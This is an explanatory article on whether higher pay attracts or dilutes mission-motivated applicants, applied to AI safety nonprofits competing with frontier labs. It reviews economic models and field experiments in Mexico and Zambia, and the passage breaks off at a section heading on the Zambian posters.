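# Whether high salaries attract or dilute mission-motivated researchers

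## What does it mean for pay to attract or dilute motivated researchers?

Charities, public agencies and research institutes often employ people who would accept less money because they want the work to succeed. A higher salary may attract more capable applicants, who tend to have good offers elsewhere, or it may attract applicants who care mostly about the salary. Economists have studied this problem mainly in government and health services. People in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, now argue about it too, because employers there compete for a small number of researchers at very different rates of pay.

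Suppose a safety nonprofit can advertise a research post at either $150,000 or $400,000 a year, with the same duties, and its director wants to know who would apply at each salary. One worry is that the higher salary would also attract people who care less about the mission. Frederico Finan, an economist who helped run a pay experiment in Mexico, gave an extreme example in an article by Krakovsky (2013) for Stanford's business school. He said that someone who takes a job for one penny must love it, whereas $100,000 also brings applicants "who are in it for the wrong reasons". His experiment gave this worry little support, at least at the wages Mexico's government was offering.

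### The employers and their funders

An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, government institute or research group whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI. For example, the nonprofit METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute tests new models for the British government. Many of the nonprofits are small enough that one researcher can change what the whole organisation works on.

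Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also employ safety researchers, often on problems close to those nonprofits study. They pay far more than most nonprofits do.

Safety nonprofits get most of their money from grants. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. A funder that approves a nonprofit's budget also approves its salaries, so it partly decides what the nonprofit pays.

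Many of the staff and donors came through effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford from about 2009 and whose members try to do the most good with the money and working time they have. Early members pledged part of their income to charity, and some took highly paid jobs to give more away. A large part of the movement later came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity, and shifted money and careers toward reducing that risk. Given that history, many people in the field still treat a willingness to live on less as a sign of commitment.

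### Four questions that get run together

A higher salary may change who applies for, accepts or stays in a job. Economists call this a selection effect. It can happen without a change in anyone's character.

Pay can also matter for who the organisation hires, which depends on whom the employer chooses from the pool and whether that person accepts. *The Personnel Economics of the State* (Finan, Olken and Pande, 2015), a survey of field experiments on government staffing, treats applying and accepting as separate steps because pay can affect each. The people hired can also be quite different from the pool. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) studied a recruitment drive for rural health workers in Zambia, where some districts saw posters about career prospects and others saw posters about serving the community. It tested whether the career posters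 drew less prosocial applicants, meaning people less willing to give something up to benefit others. The average applicant in the career districts scored lower, 2.34 against 2.51, though the gap was small enough to be chance. There was no gap among the applicants with the best exam results, whom the hiring panels strongly favoured.

High pay could crowd out motivation, meaning that the reward reduces a person's own motivation once they are in the job. Some economists also use "crowding out" for selection, or pay's effect on who takes the job, which is unhelpful because the two problems call for different remedies. More careful interviewing can help with selection, but not with a researcher whose interest fades after a pay rise. The two are also hard to tell apart from outside, because a well-paid employee who doesn't care much may have arrived that way or become so. Ashraf and colleagues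 dealt with this by giving every recruit the same information about career prospects and training them all together for a year. The two groups they compared then faced the same incentives, so differences in their later work should come from who had joined.

Donors, officials, journalists and future applicants all draw conclusions about an organisation from its salaries, and US charities have to list their best-paid staff in public tax filings. Two donors could look at the same researcher's $400,000 salary and disagree about whether it shows that the organisation is serious about talent or that it wastes money.

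### A lower average or fewer people

Dilution is a fall in the average mission motivation of applicants or staff. It can happen while the number of motivated people stays the same, or even while it rises. Here is an invented case:

- At $150,000, 20 people apply and 15 of them care strongly about the mission (75 per cent).
- At $400,000, 100 people apply and 30 of them care strongly about the mission (30 per cent).

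The higher salary has diluted the pool and doubled the number of motivated people in it. Whether this helps the director depends on screening, meaning everything an employer does to learn about applicants before hiring. If she drew a name at random, her chance of getting a motivated researcher would fall from three in four to three in ten. If she could spot motivation perfectly, she would have 30 motivated researchers to choose from instead of 15, and the most able of 30 is likely to be better than the most able of 15. Real employers' ability to screen falls between these extremes, and they also have five times as many applications to read. Finan told Krakovsky that employers who cannot screen quickly and accurately will almost surely run into new problems when they raise pay.

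Suppose instead that only 10 of the 100 applicants at $400,000 care strongly, because some committed people decided from the salary that this was the wrong sort of place. Average motivation drops again, but this time the director has lost committed applicants, and interviews can't recover people who never applied. An experimenter therefore needs to report the number of strongly motivated applicants as well as average motivation.

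People who object to high pay sometimes call less committed applicants careerists, meaning people who take a mission job mainly for pay, status or advancement. The term has no standard measure. The 70 less committed applicants in the first case could include someone who cares a fair amount about AI risk and has three children, and the word may not fit her.

### Why motivation matters in research

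Mission motivation is how much a person values the purpose of the work, apart from pay and career. Economists usually express it as a sum of money. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013), the paper on the Mexican experiment, models the value of a public job as the wage plus an extra amount that differs from person to person. For a researcher whose extra amount is $100,000, the safety post at $150,000 is as attractive as an otherwise similar job without the mission at $250,000.

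That definition is ambiguous about where the extra amount comes from. In the Mexican model, it comes from holding the job. In Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), a much-used model of mission-driven organisations, it comes from the project succeeding. A researcher might take a pay cut for the colleagues and standing that come with a safety job, without caring much whether the research reduces any risk. Motivation gives researchers a reason to work harder only if they value the project's success.

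Besley and Ghatak also tie motivation to a particular mission. In their model, a worker gets more from success at an employer who shares his aims than at one with a different cause. Their examples of motivated workers include researchers committed to advancing knowledge. At a safety organisation, such researchers may follow the most interesting problem, which might not be the one that makes AI safer.

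Motivation would matter less if employers could pay for results. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a lecture given in April, shows why with a short formula. A worker chooses effort e, which is also the probability that the project succeeds, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success is worth θ to him for its own sake. The employer cannot see success directly. It sees a signal that is right with probability q, and pays a bonus b when the signal is good. A little more effort makes success more likely, which brings the worker θ and raises his chance of the bonus from 1 − q to q. He keeps adding effort until the extra cost equals the extra gain, which gives

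e = b(2q − 1) + θ.

With a bonus of 0.4, a worker whose mission motivation (θ) is 0.2 exerts effort of 0.6 when the employer judges results perfectly (q = 1), and a worker with no mission motivation exerts 0.4. When the employer's signal is right only 60 per cent of the time (q = 0.6), their efforts fall to 0.28 and 0.08. At q = 0.5 the signal is no better than chance, so the bonus has no effect on effort and all the effort comes from θ.

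In much research, results are a poor guide to effort. A year without results may mean bad luck, a hard problem or a researcher who has stopped trying, and a manager often can't tell which. In AI safety, success is also hard to observe because it may consist of a disaster that never occurs. Ghatak also considers a worker who divides his time between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. His effort on the unmeasured task equals θ whatever the bonus is, unless the two tasks compete for his energy, in which case a larger bonus for the measured task reduces his effort on the other. For a safety researcher, the measured task might be publishing papers, and the unmeasured one checking whether a reassuring result is true.

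The formula doesn't include a flat salary. A fixed payment doesn't change effort, since people receive it whether or not the project succeeds, so in this framework raising a salary from $150,000 to $400,000 can affect the work only by changing who does it. (Fear of losing a very good job could also make people work harder, but only if the employer can detect slacking.) In *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, a review of the theory, Besley and Ghatak (2018) therefore stress selection, because whom an organisation hires matters a great deal when outcomes are hard to measure and people differ in motivation.

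A researcher's ability matters as well as their motivation. In Ashraf and colleagues' model of the Zambian health workers, prosocial people produce more because they try harder, and able people produce more from the same effort. Hiring people who are more able but less prosocial could therefore raise or lower total output. Nava Ashraf said of the results in the AEA's *Finding the best person for the job* (2020) that "a little bit of difference in talent can make a huge difference in outcomes."

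*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same idea to a hypothetical search at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. The Centre could consider only candidates who promise to give away everything they earn above a modest sum. This would ensure that it hired somebody committed, but the essay argues that it would be foolish for such an influential post, because the best candidate might be unwilling or unable to make the sacrifice.

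### How economists measure motivation

Experimenters need some way of measuring motivation before they can say that pay has changed it, and all the usual ways have faults.

The most common measure is a questionnaire. Researchers who study government call mission motivation towards public work "public service motivation", and usually measure it with a scale that James Perry published in 1996. The version Dal Bó and colleagues gave to applicants in Mexico has 40 statements on compassion, civic duty, self-sacrifice, social justice and attitudes to policy making, each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). A high score doesn't show that a person is interested in AI.

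People also overstate their motivation on such forms. Kim and Kim (2016), in *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, tested for this in South Korea with a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who really hold that view. Kim and Kim found evidence that ordinary survey answers were inflated. In the United States, *Ethnic Differences in Social Desirability Bias* reports that the bias is associated with both higher motivation scores and higher reported job satisfaction, so part of the apparent link between the two comes from the bias. Job applicants have even more reason than survey respondents to present themselves well.

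Another problem, which may be as serious, is that standard measures in public service surveys do a poor job of separating people near the top of the scale, according to the World Bank's *Government Analytics Handbook*. If nearly everyone scores between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, two groups of applicants can differ a good deal in commitment and still get similar averages. Applicants to a safety nonprofit would probably bunch this way, so a finding of "no difference in motivation" between its pay levels would be weaker evidence of equal commitment than it seemed.

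The Zambian measure combined two answers. Applicants said whether they expected to be living in the community in five to ten years, and they chose which picture of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", best described them, with more overlap meaning a closer tie. The first question may partly measure ambition, because a person who hopes to train as a doctor may expect to move away however much she cares about her neighbours.

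Past behaviour is harder to exaggerate than an opinion. Dal Bó and colleagues asked about volunteering and charity work, and other researchers look at donations. But a student with free evenings can volunteer more easily than a parent with two jobs, and some people volunteer to improve a CV. Donations depend on income, and $1,000 is a larger sacrifice for a charity worker than for an engineer at a frontier lab. The pay cut a person will accept is the measure closest to the definition, but it also depends on wealth, since someone with savings can accept a cut more easily.

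Another measure of motivation is the dictator game, in which a player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to give to a stranger or a charity. The recipient has no say, so the player has no strategic reason to be generous. The stakes are usually small, and in Mexico the games involved no real money. Giving away a few dollars is also very different from caring about one mission for years. Still, Finan and colleagues cite a study of student nurses in South Africa in which those who gave more to patients in the game were later more likely to take hardship posts in rural areas.

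They report similar evidence for the questionnaires. Clinic doctors in Punjab, Pakistan, who scored higher on public service motivation were much less likely to shirk or falsify health reports. These are correlations, though, and experimenters can't randomly assign motivation. Prosocial people also tend to differ in personality, so a doctor with a high score may turn up every morning because she is conscientious rather than because she wants to serve the public.

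## Why might higher pay change who applies?

Someone deciding whether to apply for a job compares it with her outside option, the best job she could have instead. Dal Bó and colleagues built a small model of that comparison to interpret their experiment in Mexico. Their model is a good starting point because most arguments about high pay are claims about different people's outside options.

Each person in the model has an outside option that pays v and a mission motivation worth π, so a job that pays w is worth w + π to her. The model also treats v as a measure of ability, since other employers usually pay more for abler people. (That is less safe for a safety nonprofit. The researcher a frontier lab would pay most may not be the best at the nonprofit's own problems.)

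Applying takes some effort, and her outside option may change before the employer makes an offer. The further w + π exceeds v on the day she applies, the likelier she is to want the job later and the more she gains from getting it. So she applies if the gap is big enough to justify the effort. Setting the required gap at zero for simplicity, she applies if

w + π ≥ v.

So the lowest salary she would apply for is v − π. A pay rise brings in everyone whose lowest salary lies between the old pay and the new, and its effect on average motivation depends on how motivated these new applicants are compared with the existing ones.

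### When motivation and outside options are unrelated

Suppose that people with good outside options are neither more nor less motivated than anyone else. Write F(x) for the share of people whose outside option pays x or less, and f(x) for the density of people at x. Among people with motivation π, the share who apply is F(w + π). A small pay rise increases applications from that group in the proportion

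f(w + π) / F(w + π).

For most common distributions, including the uniform and the normal, this ratio shrinks as w + π grows. Applications from the least motivated people grow fastest in percentage terms, because most of the highly motivated people had already applied, so the average motivation of the pool falls. Average ability rises because most people with poor outside options had also applied already, and the newcomers tend to have good ones.

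In an invented example, 90 people each have an outside option worth $150,000 or $300,000 and motivation worth $0, $75,000 or $150,000. Each of the six combinations has 15 people.

| Salary | Applicants | Average motivation | Average outside option | Motivated applicants with an outside option of 300 | Unmotivated applicants with an outside option of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 60 | 93.75 | 187.5 | 15 | 0 |
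| 230 | 75 | 90 | 210 | 30 | 0 |
| 300 | 90 | 75 | 225 | 30 | 15 |

Average motivation falls with each raise, but the two raises attract different people. The raise to 230 brings in 15 people who have good outside options and care about the work, though less intensely than the 15 such people who had already applied. It also increases the share of applicants with any motivation from 75 to 80 per cent. A director who looked only at the average would count this as dilution and might reject a worthwhile raise. The 15 people added by the raise to 300 all have good outside options and no motivation. If the director can't tell motivated applicants from unmotivated ones, she has a reason to stop at 230.

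### When people with better options care more

Dal Bó and colleagues also consider a case in which people with better outside options (v) are more motivated (π). For simplicity, they assume that everyone with the same motivation has the same outside option. The lowest salary a person would accept is still v − π. If v rises by more than a dollar for every extra dollar of π, the most motivated people need the highest salaries, and a low salary attracts the least motivated.

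In a simple example, there are equal numbers of three types of researcher, with outside options of 150, 250 and 400 and motivation of 0, 50 and 100. The lowest salary each type will accept is its outside option minus its motivation, which gives 150, 200 and 300. At a salary of 160, only the unmotivated type applies, so average motivation is 0. At 210, the middle type also applies and the average rises to 25. At 300, all three types apply and the average is 50. In this example, higher pay raises both the average ability and the average motivation of applicants.

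Higher pay can lower applicants' average motivation even when more motivated researchers have better outside options. If the outside options were 150, 180 and 210, with the same motivation as before, the lowest acceptable salaries would be 150, 130 and 110. The most motivated type would then apply first, and each raise that brought in another type would lower the average.

Dal Bó and colleagues use this case as a contrast to help interpret their data, and say it isn't meant as a general account. We can only guess whether it fits AI safety. The people who understand advanced AI best may be both the best paid and the most worried about it. Pay for AI researchers varies by hundreds of thousands of dollars, so v could well rise faster than π. But many very well-paid engineers aren't worried at all.

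Both cases assume that everyone who applies has the same chance of an offer. That assumption fits the Mexican programme, which chose its hires at random from the eligible candidates, but it fits a research organisation poorly. Suppose an application takes a week that a researcher values at $3,000, and the job would be worth $200,000 more to her than her current one. She would apply if she had a one-in-ten chance of an offer, because her expected gain would be $20,000, but not if she had a one-in-a-hundred chance, because it would be only $2,000. Dal Bó and colleagues note that when candidates' chances differ, other patterns become possible, including one in which people at the bottom and the top of the range apply and those in the middle don't.

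### The ablest applicants at a low salary

At a salary of 160 in the table, only the most motivated people with an outside option of 300 apply, because the others would not take the pay cut. Ashraf and colleagues derive a general version of this result in their model of the Zambian health workers, which also allows for more able and more prosocial applicants being more likely to be selected.

They assume that ability and prosociality are unrelated in the population. Ability raises earnings more in other work than in the health job, because a farmer or trader keeps whatever extra she produces. So the more able someone is, the more she must care about her community to prefer the health job. The most able applicant is therefore also the most prosocial, whatever the job pays.

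Better pay or prospects then have two effects. Some people who were previously too well off elsewhere to consider the job now apply, and they are very prosocial, since otherwise they still wouldn't come. Further down the range of ability, people need less prosociality than before to find the job worthwhile, so less prosocial ones come in. Average prosociality could go either way. (So could the number of applicants, because weaker candidates may give up when they expect stronger competition.)

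The outcome therefore depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. If it hires at random and the average applicant has become less prosocial, it will get more capable people who care less. It will avoid that drop in prosociality if it hires the most capable applicants. The recruits in Zambia looked more like people hired the second way.

This argument no longer holds if pay is high enough. At a salary of 300 in the table, everyone with an outside option of 300 applies, including those who don't care about the mission. An employer who hired only from that group would get average motivation of 75, down from 150 at a salary of 160. The argument holds only if there are still abler people whom the salary alone would not attract. If the table also included 45 people with an outside option of 450, again split equally between the three levels of motivation, only the 15 most motivated of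 them would apply at 300, and the ablest applicants would again be the most motivated.

Safety nonprofits that pay far less than frontier labs can probably infer something about their applicants' motives. A researcher who could join a lab but applies to a nonprofit instead must have some reason other than money, although it might be the city or the colleagues rather than the mission. A lab that pays more than anyone else can't infer this about its applicants.

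### Low pay as a filter

Some economists have argued that employers should deliberately offer low pay to select for motivated applicants. *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (Handy and Katz, 1998) considers an employer that can test an applicant's ability but not her motivation. By committing to a low wage, the employer ensures that the able people who apply are also motivated. According to *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of pay in Canadian nonprofits, Handy and Katz would combine the low wage with benefits specific to the institution, such as autonomy, flexible work and chances to develop skills. The whole package still has to be competitive, but freedom to do a particular kind of work appeals mainly to people who want to do it, whereas cash is useful to anyone.

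The same study surveyed 377 executive directors, and 89 per cent of them thought they earned at least $10,000 less than they would in a similar for-profit job. Eighty per cent had volunteered in the past year, compared with 27 per cent of Canadians generally. One would expect this if low pay selected for commitment, but the directors were guessing at what they could earn elsewhere. American tax records suggest that the typical sacrifice is small. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?*, a 2020 study, found that the average nonprofit worker earned 5.5 per cent less than the average for-profit worker. It followed people who changed employers and attributed four-fifths of the gap to differences between the workers themselves, which leaves a penalty of about 1 per cent for working at a nonprofit. The penalty was much larger at classic charities than at nonprofits that operate more like businesses,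 so low pay may select strongly for commitment at a charity and very little at a big nonprofit hospital.

If an employer pays too little, nobody suitable may apply. Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) add this risk to the theory in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*. Handy and Katz had assumed an unlimited supply of applicants of every type, but in Delfgaauw and Dur's model each worker sees the advertisement only with some probability. If the wage is so low that only the most motivated worker would accept it, and she doesn't see the advertisement, the post stays empty. The low wage has also put off someone almost as motivated. The best wage balances a higher chance of filling the post against a higher cost and the lower expected motivation of the person hired.

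The best wage to offer depends on whether the employer can observe applicants' motivation. If it can, it picks the most motivated applicant, and a higher wage costs money but doesn't worsen the choice. If it can't, a higher wage makes it more likely to pick someone less motivated. Delfgaauw and Dur also consider applicants who can prove their motivation but may not want to, because revealing how much they want the job could bring a lower offer. A guaranteed minimum salary gives them a reason to reveal it, which removes the selection problem. They also find that a guaranteed minimum helps attract motivated people, while capping pay, as Handy and Katz's argument suggests, achieves nothing if applying takes any time, effort or money.

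In the best-known version of the filter argument, *The Economics of Vocation* (Heyes, 2003) divides potential nurses into those with a vocation and those without. A nurse with a vocation enjoys the work enough to accept lower pay, and she gives better care than any contract could enforce. Motivation is again unrelated to outside options, which have the same distribution in both groups, so a higher wage lowers the share of nurses with a vocation.

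The fall in the share of applicants with a vocation can be small. Suppose half of all potential nurses have a vocation worth £10,000 a year to them, and the pay that potential nurses could get elsewhere is spread evenly between zero and £80,000. Doubling the wage from £20,000 to £40,000 lowers the share of applicants with a vocation from 60 to 56 per cent. It also increases their number by two-thirds, so a hospital short of nurses might accept the lower share.

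Heyes accepts that a health service can get more nurses by paying more, but says that doing so costs more than the extra wages. That additional cost is smaller if the employer can detect a vocation, but his model leaves out interviews and tests and assumes the employer can't. He also suggests letting nurses spend more of their time at the bedside and less on administration. In his model only nurses with a vocation value bedside time, so the change would attract more of them.

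Nelson and Folbre (2006), in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*, replied that a vocation doesn't guarantee skill, and good nursing depends heavily on clinical and technical knowledge. Heyes's model doesn't account for skill separately, which is a serious gap. They added that some caring nurses need a well-paid job to support their families. They also argued that if low pay selects the best nurses, hospitals should rely entirely on volunteers. This argument is weaker, because the health service in Heyes's model values the total amount of care as well as the quality of the average nurse, and very low pay would attract hardly any nurses.

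A low salary selects people for whom v − π is small, either because π is large or because v is small. At 160 in the table, a quarter of the applicants have no motivation and just lack a better offer. A well-paid spouse can also make a low salary acceptable. A safety organisation that pays $80,000 and regards its staff as committed may partly be selecting people without children, or people whom nobody else has tried to hire.

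### Which mission?

Someone who worries about AI may be keener on some jobs that might help than on others, which the single measure of motivation used so far ignores. In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivation depends on whether the worker shares the employer's mission. Suppose a project's success is worth 0.5 to an employer, 0.3 to a worker who shares its mission and 0.1 to a worker who prefers a different one. If neither worker has a good outside option, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its own valuation and the worker's, which is 0.1 for the well-matched worker and 0.2 for the other. Effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker places on success, so the well-matched worker's effort is 0.4 and the other's is 0.3, a quarter less despite twice the bonus.

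Besley and Ghatak show that if workers and employers can change partners freely, the only stable arrangement matches each worker with an employer who shares their mission, because such a pair has more value to divide. In practice, people don't know enough about each other, and searching takes time. A nonprofit can therefore attract motivated people by being precise about its aims, which costs much less than raising salaries and doesn't drive off people with families. But closely matched staff tend to resist change, which could be awkward in AI safety, where priorities change quickly. If a donor makes a grant conditional on a new mission, staff may also lose interest in the work.

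Market pay still affects a mission-driven employer whose workers share its mission. When for-profit employers compete for the same workers and are productive enough, the mission-driven employer has to raise what it offers to keep them, although it can still offer less by the amount they value the mission. Higher pay at frontier labs would therefore raise what a nonprofit must offer, even to researchers who would prefer to work at the nonprofit.

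Frontier labs complicate this further, because they employ safety researchers too. Delfgaauw and Dur note that the case for low pay weakens if other employers offer jobs with the same intrinsic appeal. Suppose the satisfaction of doing safety work is worth $100,000 a year to a researcher, and she would get the same satisfaction at a lab. It then gives her no reason to prefer the nonprofit, so a low salary there deters her as much as it deters someone with no interest in safety. If she would get only half the satisfaction at the lab, she would accept up to $50,000 less to work at the nonprofit. The nonprofit's low salary then selects partly for people who think safety work at a lab is worth little. Some of them care a great deal about safety, but so do some of the people who choose the lab.

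### What applicants infer from the salary

In all these models, a higher salary may mean more competition for the job, but it doesn't change a person's view of the work or make her want the job less. It can do both if she treats pay as a signal of what the job is like.

Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, modelled how pay might change who applies for a health job in Uganda that combined visiting households with selling goods such as soap and salt. Applicants didn't know how much time they would spend on each. Someone who heard that the job paid well might conclude that she would spend most of her time selling. Higher pay would then make the job more lucrative but less useful in her eyes.

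Suppose that when advertised pay rises from 100 to 200, applicants' estimate of the share of time spent on health work falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The job's total value rises from 180 to 250 for a person who would value full-time health work at 100, but falls from 500 to 450 for a person who would value it at 500. If each has an outside option worth 475, the first person applies at neither salary and the second applies only at the lower one. Higher pay can then lower both average motivation and the number of motivated applicants, whereas in Dal Bó and colleagues' basic model, where everyone has the same chance of an offer, it can lower average motivation but not the number of motivated applicants.

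In Deserranno's model, workers can also quit. Once hired, they learn how they really spend their time and what they earn. Those who value the health work enough stay however little they sell, while those who came for the money may quit if they earn less than they expected. An employer that advertises high earnings could therefore fill more posts at first but have fewer workers later.

Applicants can reasonably take higher pay as a sign that a job is more commercial, because socially useful jobs often pay less. Deserranno found that people did this in Uganda, where the job was new to the villages. But applicants only need to rely on pay in this way when they don't know the job. If they already know how they would spend their time, or the employer tells them, higher pay brings in more people without putting off the committed ones.

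People could also take high pay as a sign that the work is difficult or unpleasant. Deserranno's model leaves out the possibility that they would think a better-paid job more socially useful, because that seemed less intuitive and her data didn't support it. The idea seems more plausible in AI safety, where a researcher might take a $400,000 salary as evidence that a funder thinks the problem is urgent. Another might decide that the organisation had become too much like a frontier lab. Applicants are more likely to draw either conclusion about a new nonprofit than about METR, whose published work already gives them a fair idea of what they would be doing.

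## What did randomised recruitment drives in Mexico and Zambia find?

Whether higher pay attracts less motivated applicants depends on how motivation and outside options are related among potential applicants, which theory can't settle. Two governments have let economists run recruitment experiments on real vacancies. In Mexico in 2011, Dal Bó and colleagues varied the salary for a community development job. In Zambia in 2010, Ashraf and colleagues varied whether posters for a new health job stressed career prospects or service to the community. The Zambian posters showed no wage, so that experiment tests the effect of career prospects, not salary.

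### Two wages in Mexico

The Mexican government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of the country's poorest municipalities, where income per head was about half the level elsewhere and drug cartels were a serious concern. Agents would identify the public services a community lacked and report to the federal government, which would then try to direct money there. The jobs were full-time and temporary, but agents could expect renewal for as long as the programme lasted.

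Recruiters advertised in 113 schools in 106 towns, most of which had a small community college. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned 65 of the towns to a wage of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) and the other 41 to 3,750 pesos. Both were good wages locally, at about the 80th and 65th percentiles.

Dal Bó and colleagues left the wage off the advertisement so that people wouldn't hear of a better offer in another town and apply there instead. Such switching could have made a small difference in pay seem to attract a great many people. Most interested people learned the wage by ringing a free number, where an operator asked where they had seen the advertisement, told them the wage for that town and gave them an exam date.

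The three-hour exam, which covered reasoning, personality and motivation, was taken by 2,254 people. The programme ruled out 379 of them for scoring below 7 out of 12 on the Raven test, in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. It divided the rest into four groups, according to the wage at their site and whether they had scored above 9. It then randomly assigned each vacancy to one of these groups and randomly picked someone from that group who lived in the right region. Each vacancy was in a particular municipality, so the distance between a person's home and the job was also random.

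Towns were assigned the higher wage at random, so differences between the two sets of applicants should be effects of the wage. Dal Bó and colleagues compared the two groups of towns on 15 characteristics, and they differed noticeably on one, the share of indigenous residents. Candidates were also chosen at random to receive offers, so the acceptance rates don't reflect a recruiter's preferences.

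### Abler applicants, and no less motivated

| Measure | Sites offering 3,750 pesos | Change at sites offering 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay in previous job (pesos) | 3,480 | +819 |
| Raven test (out of 12) | 8.49 | +0.51 |
| Had worked before | 46% | +17 points |
| Public service motivation (index) | 0 | +0.092 |
| Given away in an imaginary sharing game (out of 50 pesos) | 23.5 | +0.04 |
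| Volunteered in the past year | 71% | −0.6 points |
| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | −9.6 points |
| Applicants per site | 18.1 | +4.7 |

The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the Raven test and were also more conscientious and less anxious. The number of applicants per site who had earned more than 5,500 pesos a month in their last job rose from 2.9 to 5.9. These people had earned more than the new job would pay, but only 14 per cent of all applicants had a job when they applied. The higher-wage sites also had fewer applicants with low Raven scores, perhaps because weaker candidates expected tougher competition.

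The motivation index averages the six parts of Perry's questionnaire, each measured in standard deviations. The effect of 0.092 has a standard error of 0.046, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.18. A small rise in motivation is likely but not certain, and a substantial fall on this measure is very unlikely. Dal Bó and colleagues tested many outcomes, and after they adjusted for this, only one of the six parts, belief in social justice, still showed a clear increase.

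The better-paid sites attracted significantly more people with motivation scores in the upper part of the range, so the unchanged average did not hide a loss of the most committed applicants. Few strongly motivated people can have decided from the salary that this was the wrong sort of job.

The results fit the version of Dal Bó and colleagues' model in which people with better outside options care more about the work, but there are other possible explanations. Applicants at the better-paid sites could have scored higher on motivation because they had more work experience, or because the traits that raise earnings also make people give more public-spirited answers.

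### Reasons to doubt the motivation result

The fall in charity work suggests the opposite. About 51 per cent of applicants at the better-paid sites had done some in the past year, against 60.5 per cent at the others, and the difference is still roughly significant after adjusting for multiple tests. Volunteering barely changed, which suggests that the fall wasn't due to a lack of spare time, even though more applicants at the better-paid sites had jobs. Someone who trusts past behaviour more than stated values could reasonably conclude that the higher wage attracted slightly less charitable people.

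All the measures of motivation, including the charity figure, rely on applicants' own accounts. Dal Bó and colleagues asked applicants to sign an honour code, collected contact details for their past employers, and found no pattern in the answers that suggested manipulation. Applicants didn't know whether the questionnaire would count toward the decision. Still, those told the job paid 5,000 pesos had more reason to make a good impression than those told 3,750. If they exaggerated more, the results would overstate how well the higher wage attracted motivated people. The sharing games can't rule this out, because the pesos were imaginary and applicants could appear generous without giving up any money.

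Among people who received offers, those with higher motivation scores were also no more likely to accept, after allowing for ability and other differences. This casts some doubt on the score, because a good measure of how much people want to do public work should help predict whether they take a public job. But with about 350 offers, the study could have missed a modest link.

Another problem is that the wage changed applicants' ability and motivation together. Suppose that at the lower wage, half the applicants have normal ability and average 3.4 on a motivation scale, and half have high ability and average 3.8, so the overall average is 3.6. At the higher wage, the two groups' averages fall to 3.3 and 3.7, but three-quarters of the applicants now have high ability, so the overall average is still 3.6. An employer comparing the two pools would see no dilution, even though applicants at each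 level of ability were less motivated on average.

Dal Bó and colleagues can't rule out that the higher wage attracted less motivated applicants at a given level of ability. To isolate that effect, they say, they would have needed one source of random variation in ability and another in motivation. They can conclude only that any such fall in motivation was too small to pull down the overall average. That is reassuring for an employer that hires at random from the pool, as the Mexican programme did among eligible candidates, but less so for one that would hire only high-ability people at either wage.

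### Did the higher wage fill more jobs?

Of those offered 3,750 pesos, 42.9 per cent took the job. At 5,000 pesos the rate was 15.1 percentage points higher, at about 58 per cent. The share who refused outright hardly changed. Most of the difference came from people the recruiters couldn't reach, whose share was 13.5 points lower at the higher wage. Three or four weeks had usually passed since the exam, and some who didn't answer had probably found other work or lost interest.

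The 15.1 points combine two opposite effects. A higher wage makes a given person more likely to accept, but it also attracts people with better alternatives, who are harder to hire. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated the wage's effect on a fixed set of people by making extreme assumptions about who the extra applicants were. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 41 points.

The Mexican drive gave a labour supply elasticity of about 2.15, meaning that each one per cent rise in pay increased the number of people the employer could hire by about 2.15 per cent. The higher wage was 33 per cent above the lower one. It brought 26.3 per cent more applicants per site and made people with offers 35.2 per cent more likely to take the job. Together, these effects imply about 71 per cent more hires (1.263 × 1.352 ≈ 1.71), and 71 divided by 33 is about 2.15.

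The elasticity estimate is uncertain because the 26 per cent rise in applicants is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about 4 fewer applicants per site to 13 more. If the wage had no effect on the number of applicants, the elasticity would be 1.07, half the published estimate. Both values fall within the range of 0.1 to 3.9 found in earlier studies without randomised wages. Dal Bó and colleagues expect the effect to shrink if competing employers raise their own pay.

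An elasticity of this size makes extra staff expensive for an employer that pays everyone in a role the same. Suppose a nonprofit has 100 staff on $100,000 each and wants one more. At an elasticity of 2.15, it must raise pay by about 0.47 per cent, or $465 a person. The new person's salary is about $100,000 and the raises for everyone else add $46,500, for a total of nearly $147,000. At an elasticity of 1.07, the total would be about $193,000.

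The higher wage made the most difference where the job was least convenient. When the job was within 100 kilometres of home, about 80 per cent of the people recruiters reached accepted it at either wage. When it was more than 200 kilometres away, 25 per cent accepted at the lower wage and about 80 per cent at the higher one. The pattern was similar for the least developed municipalities. This suggests that interest in public service was not enough to get many applicants to take lower-wage jobs in the places that most needed agents.

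Dal Bó and colleagues report on recruitment, not job performance. J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, notes in its summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, that the study didn't examine whether applicants who looked more capable performed better once hired. A person with a high Raven score and a good previous salary might be a poor judge of what a mountain village needs.

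### Two posters in Zambia

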